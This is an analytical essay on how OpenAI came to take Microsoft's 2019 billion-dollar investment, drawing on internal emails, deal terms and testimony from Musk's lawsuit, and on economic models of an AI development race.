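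The Foundation therefore gave up most of what it would have gained from an extraordinary success in return for a large stake that has value now. It kept a small part of that potential gain through a warrant, a right to acquire more shares at a set price, which will pay off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

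## Microsoft's first billion dollars

In January 2018 Microsoft turned down OpenAI's request for heavily discounted computing. Eighteen months later it agreed to invest $1 billion. In between, OpenAI had created a company that could sell stakes to investors, and Microsoft's executives had learned how far behind Google they were in training language models.

### Kevin Scott's question about the donors

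Altman brought Microsoft a new proposal in March 2018, within weeks of the refusal and shortly after Musk left OpenAI's board. According to the January 2026 ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Altman said OpenAI planned a "new commercial venture" selling hardware and services for training AI. The plan resembled the research and hardware company that Brockman had outlined in July 2017, when the founders hoped to merge with Cerebras.

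Nadella circulated the plan, and on 7 March Scott, his chief technology officer, replied, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Scott could not imagine that they had funded an open project to gather machine learning talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

Musk's lawyers presented the email as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission before it invested. Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited it when she let the claim against Microsoft go to trial. Scott first explained the email publicly in May 2026, when he testified that he had only been asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, GeekWire reported. OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google's cloud, and he worried that new talks would be "a big distraction" for two organizations that were behind Google. The donor he had in mind was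 his friend Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member, not Musk.

Scott may well have been thinking of Hoffman, but his reading of the question as one about legal authority alone is harder to accept. Someone asking only about that would have no reason to write "ideologically" or to contrast an open effort with a closed one. Scott also testified that he had not known at the time whether OpenAI released its work openly. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, told him that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet".

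The email is good evidence of how the plan looked in 2018 to a well-informed outsider, who saw at once that the donors might object. It does not prove that Microsoft knew of any promise to Musk.

### Dinner in Menlo Park

Scott learned more later that year over dinner in Menlo Park, California, with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. Altman was leaving Y Combinator to run OpenAI full time. OpenAI had created a capped-profit company, a structure Scott found "surprising and interesting", and was raising $500 million for it. Hoffman was investing in the company and joining the nonprofit's board.

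For Scott, this answered the question about Hoffman but not the one about the other donors, who had no stake in the new company. Hoffman, who would soon be a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI, was an effective go-between, but he poorly represented people who had simply given money away. In private messages from October 2022, Altman wrote that Hoffman had been "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done" and had supported OpenAI "in a moment where no one else would". Heath (2026) includes the messages in a selection of trial evidence, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

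Musk's lawyers date the dinner to November 2018 and say Scott then told Nadella that OpenAI's structure offered "a commercial vehicle for monetizing Open AI IP".

The $500 million round seems to have fallen well short. Microsoft's billion made up 85 percent of everything the limited partners had contributed, according to internal documents that GeekWire examined. If so, the total was about $1.18 billion, and all the other investors together had put in roughly $176 million. That is about a third of Altman's target and only a third more than the $130.5 million that donors gave OpenAI from 2016 to 2019. (The 85 percent is a rounded figure, and some investors may have paid later.)

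Becoming a company did not by itself bring OpenAI billions. Ordinary investors, offered up to 100 times their money, put in slightly more than donors had given. OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft, which wanted more than a financial return.

### Six months to copy a Google model

The best evidence of what Microsoft wanted is an email that Scott sent to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, less than six weeks before the companies announced the deal. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). The published version has long redactions.

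In the email, released as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to produce the most impressive game-playing program. "That was a mistake," he wrote. The laboratories had developed new data centers, chips, networks and software to train those programs. Scott began to take the laboratories seriously when they used this infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily reproduce.

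His example was BERT, a Google language model that helps a search engine match questions with answers. The large version has 340 million parameters. Although Microsoft had the design, it needed about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into its products and move on to larger models.

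Scott saw in Microsoft's own tests that Google had just gained 10 percentage points on one measure of how well search engines answer questions. He thought Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". When he looked into the gaps between the two companies in training models, he "got very, very worried". Microsoft's deep learning teams were small and not used to working at a large scale, and he judged that the company was "multiple years behind the competition".

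Eighteen months earlier, Karpathy had told Musk that other laboratories could rebuild any published advance almost immediately. Microsoft's trouble reproducing BERT is a strong counterexample. The company had one of the largest clouds in the world and, according to Fortune (2019), more than $100 billion in cash. But it lacked both people who had trained such models and machines arranged for one very large job, the kind Sutskever had considered decisive in 2017.

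OpenAI had experience training large models but lacked money. Its GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model Microsoft had struggled with. Microsoft could provide the money in exchange for OpenAI's expertise, and competition from Google gave both organizations a reason to work together.

Nadella forwarded the email to Hood, the chief financial officer, the same day. He told her it explained "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure engineers delivered. Scott was arguing for a deal he favored, so he had reason to emphasize the danger. But he was writing in confidence to people who could easily check how long the BERT project had taken.

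OpenAI and Microsoft feared Google for different reasons. OpenAI's founders worried that Google would control AGI, and they took Microsoft's money to keep AGI out of one company's hands. Microsoft wanted to compete with Google's products. In the public parts of his email, Scott worried about search results, Gmail and how quickly Google could turn research into products.

### The board memo and Gates's objection

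That same month Scott and Hood wrote a confidential memo asking Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead by using its own systems for training AI and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. Without OpenAI, he wrote, "gaps in experience and talent" would make it "time-consuming and risky" for Microsoft to build its own program.

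The memo also argued that OpenAI would benefit Azure. Scott wanted what he called a "frontier AI workload", a customer from whose demands Microsoft would learn what it had to build next. Google had such customers in-house. In January 2018 Scott had complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips, but now its demand for chips was part of its appeal. Zander, the head of Azure, had seen this advantage in August 2017, when he objected to the Dota request but called its size "a good forcing function for the fleet".

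Gates preferred that Microsoft build the technology in-house. Nadella said in a deposition that Gates had been clear about "wanting us to just do our own". In an interview, Nadella recalled Gates predicting, "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*).

Gates had a reasonable point, since Microsoft would be paying another organization to develop technology central to its own business. Nadella accepted much of this at the trial, where he testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. He called the decision a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, and its own AI teams would have to give up scarce computing power.

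Nadella has said that he and Scott went ahead because they considered OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. This account is flattering in light of ChatGPT's later success, but the June email, in which Scott wrote that language models had changed his mind, supports it.

Microsoft seems to have cared more about OpenAI's change of research than its change of legal form. But becoming a company made OpenAI's price easier to justify, because Microsoft received a claim on future profits as well as the technology.

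### What Microsoft received

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the investment on 22 July 2019. OpenAI (2019) wrote that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power". It said the most obvious way to pay for this was to build a product, but "that would mean changing our focus". Karpathy had made the same objection to a for-profit OpenAI in January 2018. Instead of building a product, OpenAI intended to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its "preferred partner".

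The post left out most of the terms. The table collects those found in the court ruling, the documents and testimony from Musk's lawsuit, and Brockman's answers to Kahn in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019).

| Subject | What Microsoft received | Limit or obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | A limited partner's stake, convertible into another form | At most $20 billion, or 20 times the investment |
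| Further investment | An option to put in a second billion | |
| Cloud computing | The exclusive right to supply both the nonprofit and the company | Microsoft had to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models |
| Technology | An exclusive license to sell one OpenAI model for a year | No rights to AGI |
| "Major Decisions" | Approval over changes of structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution | It could block a decision but not impose one |
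| Nonprofit's board | The right to a seat | Unused as of July 2019 |

Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion and that the company then held half of it back to "press OpenAI to commercialize". They were arguing a case, but the amount is consistent with both the option on a second billion and the larger sum Altman had mentioned to Musk in March.

Under the approval rights, a major decision needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed more than half of the partnership's capital. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it alone could give or withhold that consent. These rights covered almost everything OpenAI had, because the nonprofit had transferred all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to OpenAI LP after creating it.

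Microsoft's veto over mergers weakened the Charter's promise to help a responsible rival that was close to AGI, because from July OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to merge with one. DeepMind, the most likely candidate, belonged to the company Microsoft was trying to catch up with. OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging.

OpenAI also gave up some openness, because it could not open-source the licensed model during Microsoft's year of exclusive use. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse if a license conflicted with the mission. He may have meant that OpenAI could choose which model to license, but by then it had already granted Microsoft a license to one.

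He described Microsoft's stake as "significant but not majority". This may be accurate as a measure of ownership, because employees also held stakes. But few readers would have guessed from it that Microsoft alone could decide how the limited partners voted.

### Cash or cloud credits

When Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal, they would not say whether the billion dollars was cash or credit for Microsoft's cloud. At a conference in October 2019, Altman said it was "cash" and not credits for Azure, Fortune reported. Kahn had also described it as a cash investment. Neither company has published an accounting of the payments, but there is no good evidence that any of the billion came as credits.

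The difference was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had agreed to buy its cloud computing only from Microsoft. Nadella told The New York Times that much of the money would eventually come back to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*. If OpenAI had kept spending the same share of its budget on cloud computing as in 2018, around $590 million of the billion would have returned as Azure sales. Microsoft would have had to spend part of that on the machines.

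Cash was still worth more to OpenAI than credits because OpenAI could use it to pay researchers, and DeepMind's best-documented advantage was in pay. The arrangement probably also suited Azure, Microsoft's cloud division. A discount would have appeared in Azure's results as a loss, which Zander had refused to accept in 2017. With an investment, Microsoft as a whole provided the money and Azure gained a large paying customer.

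### Hood's remark about the cap

On 14 July, eight days before the announcement, Hood told Nadella, Scott and other executives that the cap on investors' returns was "larger than 90% of public companies". She was therefore not sure that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but she considered the cap Altman's decision.

She was presumably comparing Microsoft's $20 billion limit with the market value of other companies. To reach that limit in ten years, the investment would have had to grow by 35 percent a year. Years later Nadella said he had not put in the money expecting "a hundred bagger", a return of a hundred times the cost, which the terms would not have allowed.

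Hood also noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its share of OpenAI's profits. This was a stronger reason than her other point to doubt that the cap protected the mission. OpenAI had designed the cap for people who only invested, but Microsoft, its largest investor, was also its only cloud supplier. The cap limited Microsoft's share of the profits but not its income from selling computing, which could keep growing as OpenAI trained larger models and served more customers.

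The public could not judge any of this in 2019. OpenAI refused to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was. According to Musk's lawyers, OpenAI had agreed, at Microsoft's request, to leave the figure out of the announcement.

### The supercomputer and GPT-3

Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The final training run probably cost at most about 1 percent of Microsoft's investment. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money for that run less than it needed a machine designed around its work, which Microsoft had its own reasons to build.

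The investment did not give OpenAI a budget as large as DeepMind's. At the 2018 rate, a billion dollars would have covered DeepMind's costs for less than a year and a half.

In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open". He added, "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

### Did Microsoft gain control?

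Microsoft's executives discussed the same question at a meeting in October 2020. Notes from the meeting contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", and the judge presumed that the missing word was OpenAI. Nadella said they needed to think through Musk's view of a "closed openai". The notes are too brief to show whether the executives believed they controlled OpenAI or worried that others would think so.

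At the trial, Musk's lawyers argued that the approval rights amounted to control. Michael Wetter, who handled the investment for Microsoft, had said in a deposition that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board and no role there. But he agreed that the approval rights covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation in 2025. In court he acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 percent of the for-profit's capital and had an effective right of approval over major transactions. He added that Microsoft had never refused a request, but this is weak evidence of OpenAI's independence, since people seldom make formal requests they expect to be rejected.

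Nadella replied that Microsoft had taken a great risk on a laboratory nobody else would fund. He told the jury that he was "proud Microsoft took the risk", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He also testified that Musk had his phone number and never called to object, in 2019 or after the later deals. Musk's silence is relevant to whether he sued too late, but has little bearing on how much power Microsoft had.

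The events of November 2023 are better evidence of whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but they are mixed. OpenAI's board fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, which was told only 10 to 15 minutes before he was. A company in control of OpenAI would have known sooner. Within days, however, Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff, and Altman was asking Nadella which new directors he would accept. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, formerly of Google's cloud business, and the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later joined the board. Nadella testified that the directors could have ignored his advice.

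Microsoft also influenced what OpenAI worked on. In 2019 OpenAI said it was taking Microsoft's money so that it would not have to change its focus by building a product. In 2022 the goal that people inside OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a senior executive. She testified that Altman told her they had to reach it to keep Microsoft investing.

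Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft could prevent OpenAI from merging or reorganizing, but it could not choose the directors, dismiss Altman or direct the research, so "captured" was too strong a word. In 2017 Musk had asked for four of seven board seats, which would have let him do all three. OpenAI's leaders refused him, and the agreement gave Microsoft much less control than he had sought. OpenAI grew more dependent on Microsoft afterward, as Microsoft came to supply nearly all of its capital and all of its cloud computing.

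Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, with returns initially capped at $12 billion and $60 billion. With the $20 billion cap from 2019, the total is $92 billion, the return Microsoft "targeted" in early 2023 according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The figure therefore looks like the most the contracts then allowed, not a forecast. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, including data centers, at more than $100 billion by June 2026. In October 2025, when the restructuring removed the caps, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. The two companies renegotiated again in the spring of 2026. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's license, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive. They also dropped the clause that could have cut Microsoft off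 from new models once OpenAI declared it had built AGI.

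## Testing whether the rivalry forced these choices

In May 2026 Altman told the jury that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. In October 2022 he had written to Musk that OpenAI "saw no alternative to a structure change" given the capital it needed. Musk's lawyers told the jury that Altman and Brockman had changed the structure to get rich.

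Both claims could be true. A founder can want to be rich and also be right that charity won't pay for the work. The dispute is easier to follow with three definitions:

- A choice is forced if no other option would have served the goal.
- A choice is forced only relative to a goal if people with that goal had no other option, but had picked the goal themselves.
- A choice is rationalized if the stated reason did not drive it, so that people would have made the same choice without that reason.

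OpenAI's Charter allowed two ways to fulfill its mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI could lead the field, or it could help others, which would take far less money. The draft that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 said OpenAI would "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in reaching the same result.

### The order of events

Musk suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015, almost 20 months before Sutskever estimated the cost of AGI. This order is some evidence that the cost of compute was a pretext for OpenAI to become a company. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Musk was objecting to how OpenAI planned to pay its researchers, and within three weeks he was drafting a statement praising the nonprofit form.

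The founders had also planned from the start for researchers to make money. In June 2015 Altman proposed giving them "significant financial upside" through shares in Y Combinator's startups. He wanted it to be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict between doing good and getting rich. Musk replied, "Agree on all." OpenAI later abandoned this separation. A researcher with a stake in OpenAI LP earns more if OpenAI's own technology makes money.

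In 2015 the founders thought that being a nonprofit would help OpenAI compete with Google. On launch day, Altman told Musk that the new recruits were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk wrote to the staff that afternoon that OpenAI was "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on its side, and that he liked the odds. The same fear of Google led to a charity in 2015 and a company in 2019, so something besides the fear must explain the change.

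The new factor in 2017 was the estimate of computing costs. The timing supports OpenAI's case, because the founders were doubting the nonprofit form the day after Sutskever sent the estimate. But a week later, before they had found out how much donors would give, Sutskever already had designing a for-profit on his list of upcoming tasks.

Brockman and Sutskever did try donors afterward, for about ten weeks. OpenAI says they decided in November 2017 to raise money for the nonprofit "for a time", and by mid-January they had moved on to the token sale. OpenAI says Musk congratulated them on a successful fundraise that month. It also says it was already clear in November that OpenAI could not remain only a nonprofit indefinitely. Brockman and Sutskever therefore began the search expecting that donations would not be enough in the long run, and ten weeks is a short time to look for very large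 gifts.

OpenAI's retreat from openness originated long before its need for investors. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email, its sender's name redacted, warning that publishing AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was the right recruitment strategy for the time being. OpenAI's later dealings with Microsoft gave it a commercial reason to keep models closed, but neither Microsoft nor the cost of compute was the original reason.

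### One argument for several plans

The founders argued for four incompatible plans by saying OpenAI had to keep pace with DeepMind. A real need can prompt several proposals, so this isn't suspicious by itself. It would be suspicious if they treated the need as urgent when arguing for their own plans but bearable when considering someone else's.

Musk did badly by that standard. He spent weeks in 2017 negotiating to set up a company. When his partners questioned his control, he told them to leave or carry on as a nonprofit, and by January 2018 he would accept either more donations or a bigger effort at Tesla. At the trial he said he had nothing against for-profit AI companies and objected only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too", Bloomberg reported. But the company he registered in 2017 would have taken over OpenAI's name and work. His wish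 for control changed less than his view of what OpenAI needed, although he may have set that wish aside for two weeks when he agreed to the token sale.

His partners' sense of how urgently OpenAI needed money also varied. Brockman thought in November 2017 that more dollars would not make OpenAI faster, and Altman believed in December 2018 that it had enough for two years. On 31 January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". In the same email he mentioned that Altman was working on a structure for raising money without a public offering. The capped-profit company was an attempt to do both, so Brockman was not necessarily being insincere. But if OpenAI had been certain it needed investors, he would hardly have written that it should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

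Altman also reportedly named different rivals to different audiences, citing Google to Musk and China to American intelligence officials. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a later argument that the race between the United States and China began largely as a fiction, and that many of the people promoting it profit through investments and lighter regulation. The quoted passage says the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. This is a fair criticism of the pitch to the intelligence agencies, which found no Chinese project of the kind Altman described. It applies less to the fear of Google, which was a real competitor with a great many chips.

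### Money they turned down

OpenAI's leaders turned down several chances to raise money, and what people give up is often a better guide to their motives than what they say. They refused a company under Musk and a merger into Tesla, mainly because of who would have control. They and Musk also dropped the token sale, mainly to protect OpenAI's reputation. Even in 2016, Musk thought that not looking like a marketing tool for Microsoft was "worth way more than $50M", a sum over four times what OpenAI spent that year.

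Leaders who cared only about catching up with Google, or only about money, would have accepted at least one of these offers. The refusals are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders sincerely objected to one person controlling AGI. OPB reports that Altman gave the same reason at the trial.

Karnofsky's possible larger gift was the only offer that depended on OpenAI staying a nonprofit, and no published document shows that anyone pursued it. OpenAI's leaders turned down money several times to avoid an owner they didn't want, but there is no clear case where they did so to avoid having owners at all. Judging by what they did, they cared most about who would be in control, then about raising money, and least about staying a nonprofit.

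The leaders also gave up fairly little by refusing. The token sale had no buyers yet, and Tesla was short of cash. OpenAI could pay its bills for 2018 with donations. By the spring of 2019 it could not count on donations to do so, and by July it had given Microsoft a veto over mergers and changes of structure. Microsoft's terms were much milder than Musk's, but the leaders were still stricter about control in 2017, when they could wait, than they were two years later.

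### Brockman's billion dollars

In August 2017, while the founders were negotiating over the company, Brockman compared the for-profit and nonprofit paths in his journal and wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer Steven Molo read the line to the jury. Brockman explained that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, Local News Matters reported. He agreed he had paid nothing for his stake in OpenAI, by then worth almost $30 billion. Molo asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the charity, and he conceded he had not. He is now one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

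Brockman could not have become a billionaire by working for a nonprofit. That summer, he and Sutskever proposed a division of shares that would have given each of them 11 percent. His stake would have been worth a billion dollars once the company was worth about $9 billion, if it had sold no new shares. He would therefore have had a reason to want a for-profit company even if compute had been free.

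The letter of 20 September 2017, reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, is better evidence than the journal because it describes how money affected Brockman and Sutskever's decisions. They told Musk and Altman that they had "allowed the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" to drive their decisions. They wrote that this was why they had not pressed Musk about control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They had nothing to gain by confessing this, and both recipients had taken part in the talks.

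Quoting only the first half of the confession makes it sound broader than it is. They were explaining why they had nearly accepted a bad deal, not why they wanted a company. They then gave up the deal and the shares that came with it. But they could hardly have hoped for a financial return within two or three years unless OpenAI became a company, so that hope must also have made them less critical of the case for becoming one.

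OpenAI replies that it needed shares to hire people. It was certainly bidding against much richer employers. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year and was paying another $800,000, and that Apple was offering $550,000 in cash. OpenAI was offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 yearly bonus. Musk told him to offer more, because without the best people in the world they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

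Even as a nonprofit, OpenAI could offer its staff equity by letting them take their bonus in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. Brockman estimated that $125,000 taken in Y Combinator stock might eventually be worth about $750,000. But the shares came from organizations run by Altman and Musk. OpenAI could not rely on SpaceX stock after falling out with Musk, and it would have needed much more of both stocks to pay the 900 people Brockman hoped to employ by the end of 2020.

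In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever complained to Zilis that the proposed employee share pool was too small. That supports the claim about hiring, since a bigger pool would have left less for the founders. Zilis also thought the two men would settle for stakes only slightly larger than a tenth of Musk's. Recruitment is therefore a good explanation for giving shares to the staff. It is a weaker one for Brockman's own fortune because he had already joined, though OpenAI did have to keep him.

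Some of the private motives were not financial. After a November 2017 meeting at which Musk predicted they would never raise $10 billion, Brockman wrote that success would show Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". When Molo asked Altman what Brockman and Sutskever had meant by his "political goals", Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California, according to The Mendocino Voice.

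Brockman's motives were mixed, and he may not have known how much each one influenced him. The argument that OpenAI needed outside capital to keep pace with DeepMind was more than a pretext, because he and Sutskever made it privately to each other and to Musk, and made some sacrifices to act on it. But it also led to the conclusion that would make them rich, and people seldom examine arguments that benefit them as carefully as they should.

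### Seven options

OpenAI's motives were mixed, but that doesn't show whether it had a choice, so the table compares seven options as they stood between summer 2017 and summer 2019. "Pace" means how well OpenAI could have kept up with Google.

| Option | Money | Control | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations only | Tens of millions a year, possibly $100 million or more | Nonprofit board | Good for a year or two, then poor |
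| Company led by Musk | At least $100 million at first | Musk, with no fixed end | Good, if investors kept paying |
| Merger into Tesla | $1 billion promised, by a company short of cash | Musk and Tesla's shareholders | Good on paper |
| Token sale | $10 billion hoped for | Nonprofit board | Very good, if the public had bought |
| Capped profit | About $1.2 billion by July 2019 | Nonprofit board, with a veto for Microsoft | Good, and ahead of Google in language |
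| Safety research without leading | Tens of millions a year would have been enough | Nonprofit board, but with no say over anyone's AGI | None |
| Assisting another laboratory | Little needed | The other laboratory's owner | The other laboratory's, perhaps slightly faster |

Among the options that kept OpenAI in the lead, the capped-profit company offered the best combination of money and control. If the goal was to keep OpenAI at the front for a decade, it would eventually have needed a similar structure. Whether it had to become a company at all depends on the options in the last two rows of the table.

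Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of AGI at OpenAI until it dissolved her team in 2024, told the jury that OpenAI needed a lot of computing power for commercial products, but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reported. She arrived after the decisions of 2017–2019 and left unhappy with the company. But her view agrees with the Charter's definition of success, which OpenAI could meet by helping others.

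Brockman had described much of what such an OpenAI might do. In January 2018 he told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He said OpenAI could advise governments, which he had heard did not trust advice from companies. It could also provide public goods to researchers and keep "the other actors honest and open" by example. None of this takes billions of dollars, and some of it is harder for an organization with investors. He also believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he was right, OpenAI could have published the solution for everyone to use. In 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the jury that making AI safe was still "an unsolved scientific problem".

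OpenAI answered in its Charter that safety and policy advocacy alone would not be enough. There are good arguments for this. Some faults may appear only in large models, and researchers who cannot afford to train one need permission to study someone else's. A company in a hurry can also ignore advice from a small charity more easily than from a competitor. But the founders never seem to have compared the two approaches in writing. In the published emails, they assumed that OpenAI had to build AGI itself and argued about how to pay for it.

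Helping another laboratory meant, in practice, helping DeepMind, which OpenAI's leaders did not trust. They could also have objected that other projects would have continued regardless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But by OpenAI's own reasoning, very few of those 72 could have afforded the necessary compute. If AGI took billions of dollars, there were only a handful of serious competitors, and it would have made a considerable difference if two of them had joined forces.

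OpenAI therefore needed outside capital if it wanted to lead, at least after about 2019. Its leaders had reasons for choosing that goal, but Google did not force them to choose it.

### What models of a race predict

The founders disagreed about whether to compete or cooperate, a question that economists and philosophers have tried to express mathematically. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI existed. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, set by luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

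The model also includes "enmity", meaning how much each team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but it also takes a bigger risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of

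*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. (If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.) With *µ* set to 1, so that the two matter equally, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
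|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The main result is that danger generally increases with more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities. However, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects.

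In these terms, founding OpenAI added a team to the race, and the founders' dread of Google was enmity. They disagreed about how much enmity to feel. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2017 that they feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, which suggests an enmity close to 1. Four months later, Brockman wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that losing the race would be better than a disaster, which implies an enmity below 1.

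The model does not account for laboratories buying capability, which is important to OpenAI's case. A team that can catch up by spending money has less need to skimp on safety, so outside capital might have made the race safer, but only if the other teams did not spend more in response and the investors did not press for speed.

Later models disagree about whether racing is inevitable. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however bad the possible catastrophe is. Everyone suffers it no matter who causes it, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between moving now and waiting, and only the fear of coming second remains. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low and cannot keep racing if it is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which deals with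 states instead of companies, a weak and only moderately hostile competitor does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, while a very hostile one close behind the leader will take the risk. A laboratory with 600 GPUs facing one with 100,000 would seem to be a weak competitor. These models cannot show that OpenAI had to race, because their results depend on levels of risk and hostility that nobody could measure in 2017.

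There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on about 340 participants who were paired in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose "Safe" to move one step or "Unsafe" to move one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Players who won or tied risked a setback. The more often they had chosen Unsafe, the higher that risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on their group.

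Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, although the experimenters had expected the higher risk to make them more careful. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Looking through the data afterward, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people chose Unsafe more often if their opponent had just done so, and also if they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was strong, but the effect of being behind was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

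This fits the founders' emails, in which news about Google usually had more influence than any estimate of the danger. But the game was played for small stakes. In September 2017, OpenAI's leaders also refused to continue on the terms available, an option the players did not have.

### Whether OpenAI made Google go faster

In November 2017, while Brockman was ranking his options, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), a paper on how talking about AI as a race affects people. They treated the risks of this race narrative separately from those of an actual race, though they thought some of the competition was real. Companies were competing for a small number of researchers, and China had announced that it meant to lead. The distinction is useful because a laboratory that believes it is in a race will behave as if it were, and its competitors will see it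 doing so.

In December 2015, Altman heard a rumor about DeepMind's counteroffers. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore any counteroffer. It would have spent that money whether or not the rumor was true.

Signs that OpenAI's growth changed what Google did before 2020 are much harder to find. DeepMind used one of OpenAI's algorithms in 2017, but researchers normally borrow published methods. Google also sold OpenAI computing power for Dota 2, which a company would be unlikely to do for a rival it considered dangerous. The documents from Musk's lawsuit come from OpenAI, Musk and Microsoft, so Google could have reacted privately without leaving any trace in them. Google clearly reacted after ChatGPT, merging its two AI groups in 2023. By then OpenAI had spent several years using Microsoft's money to scale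 up its models, so the investment it had sought to keep pace with Google eventually helped push Google to move faster.

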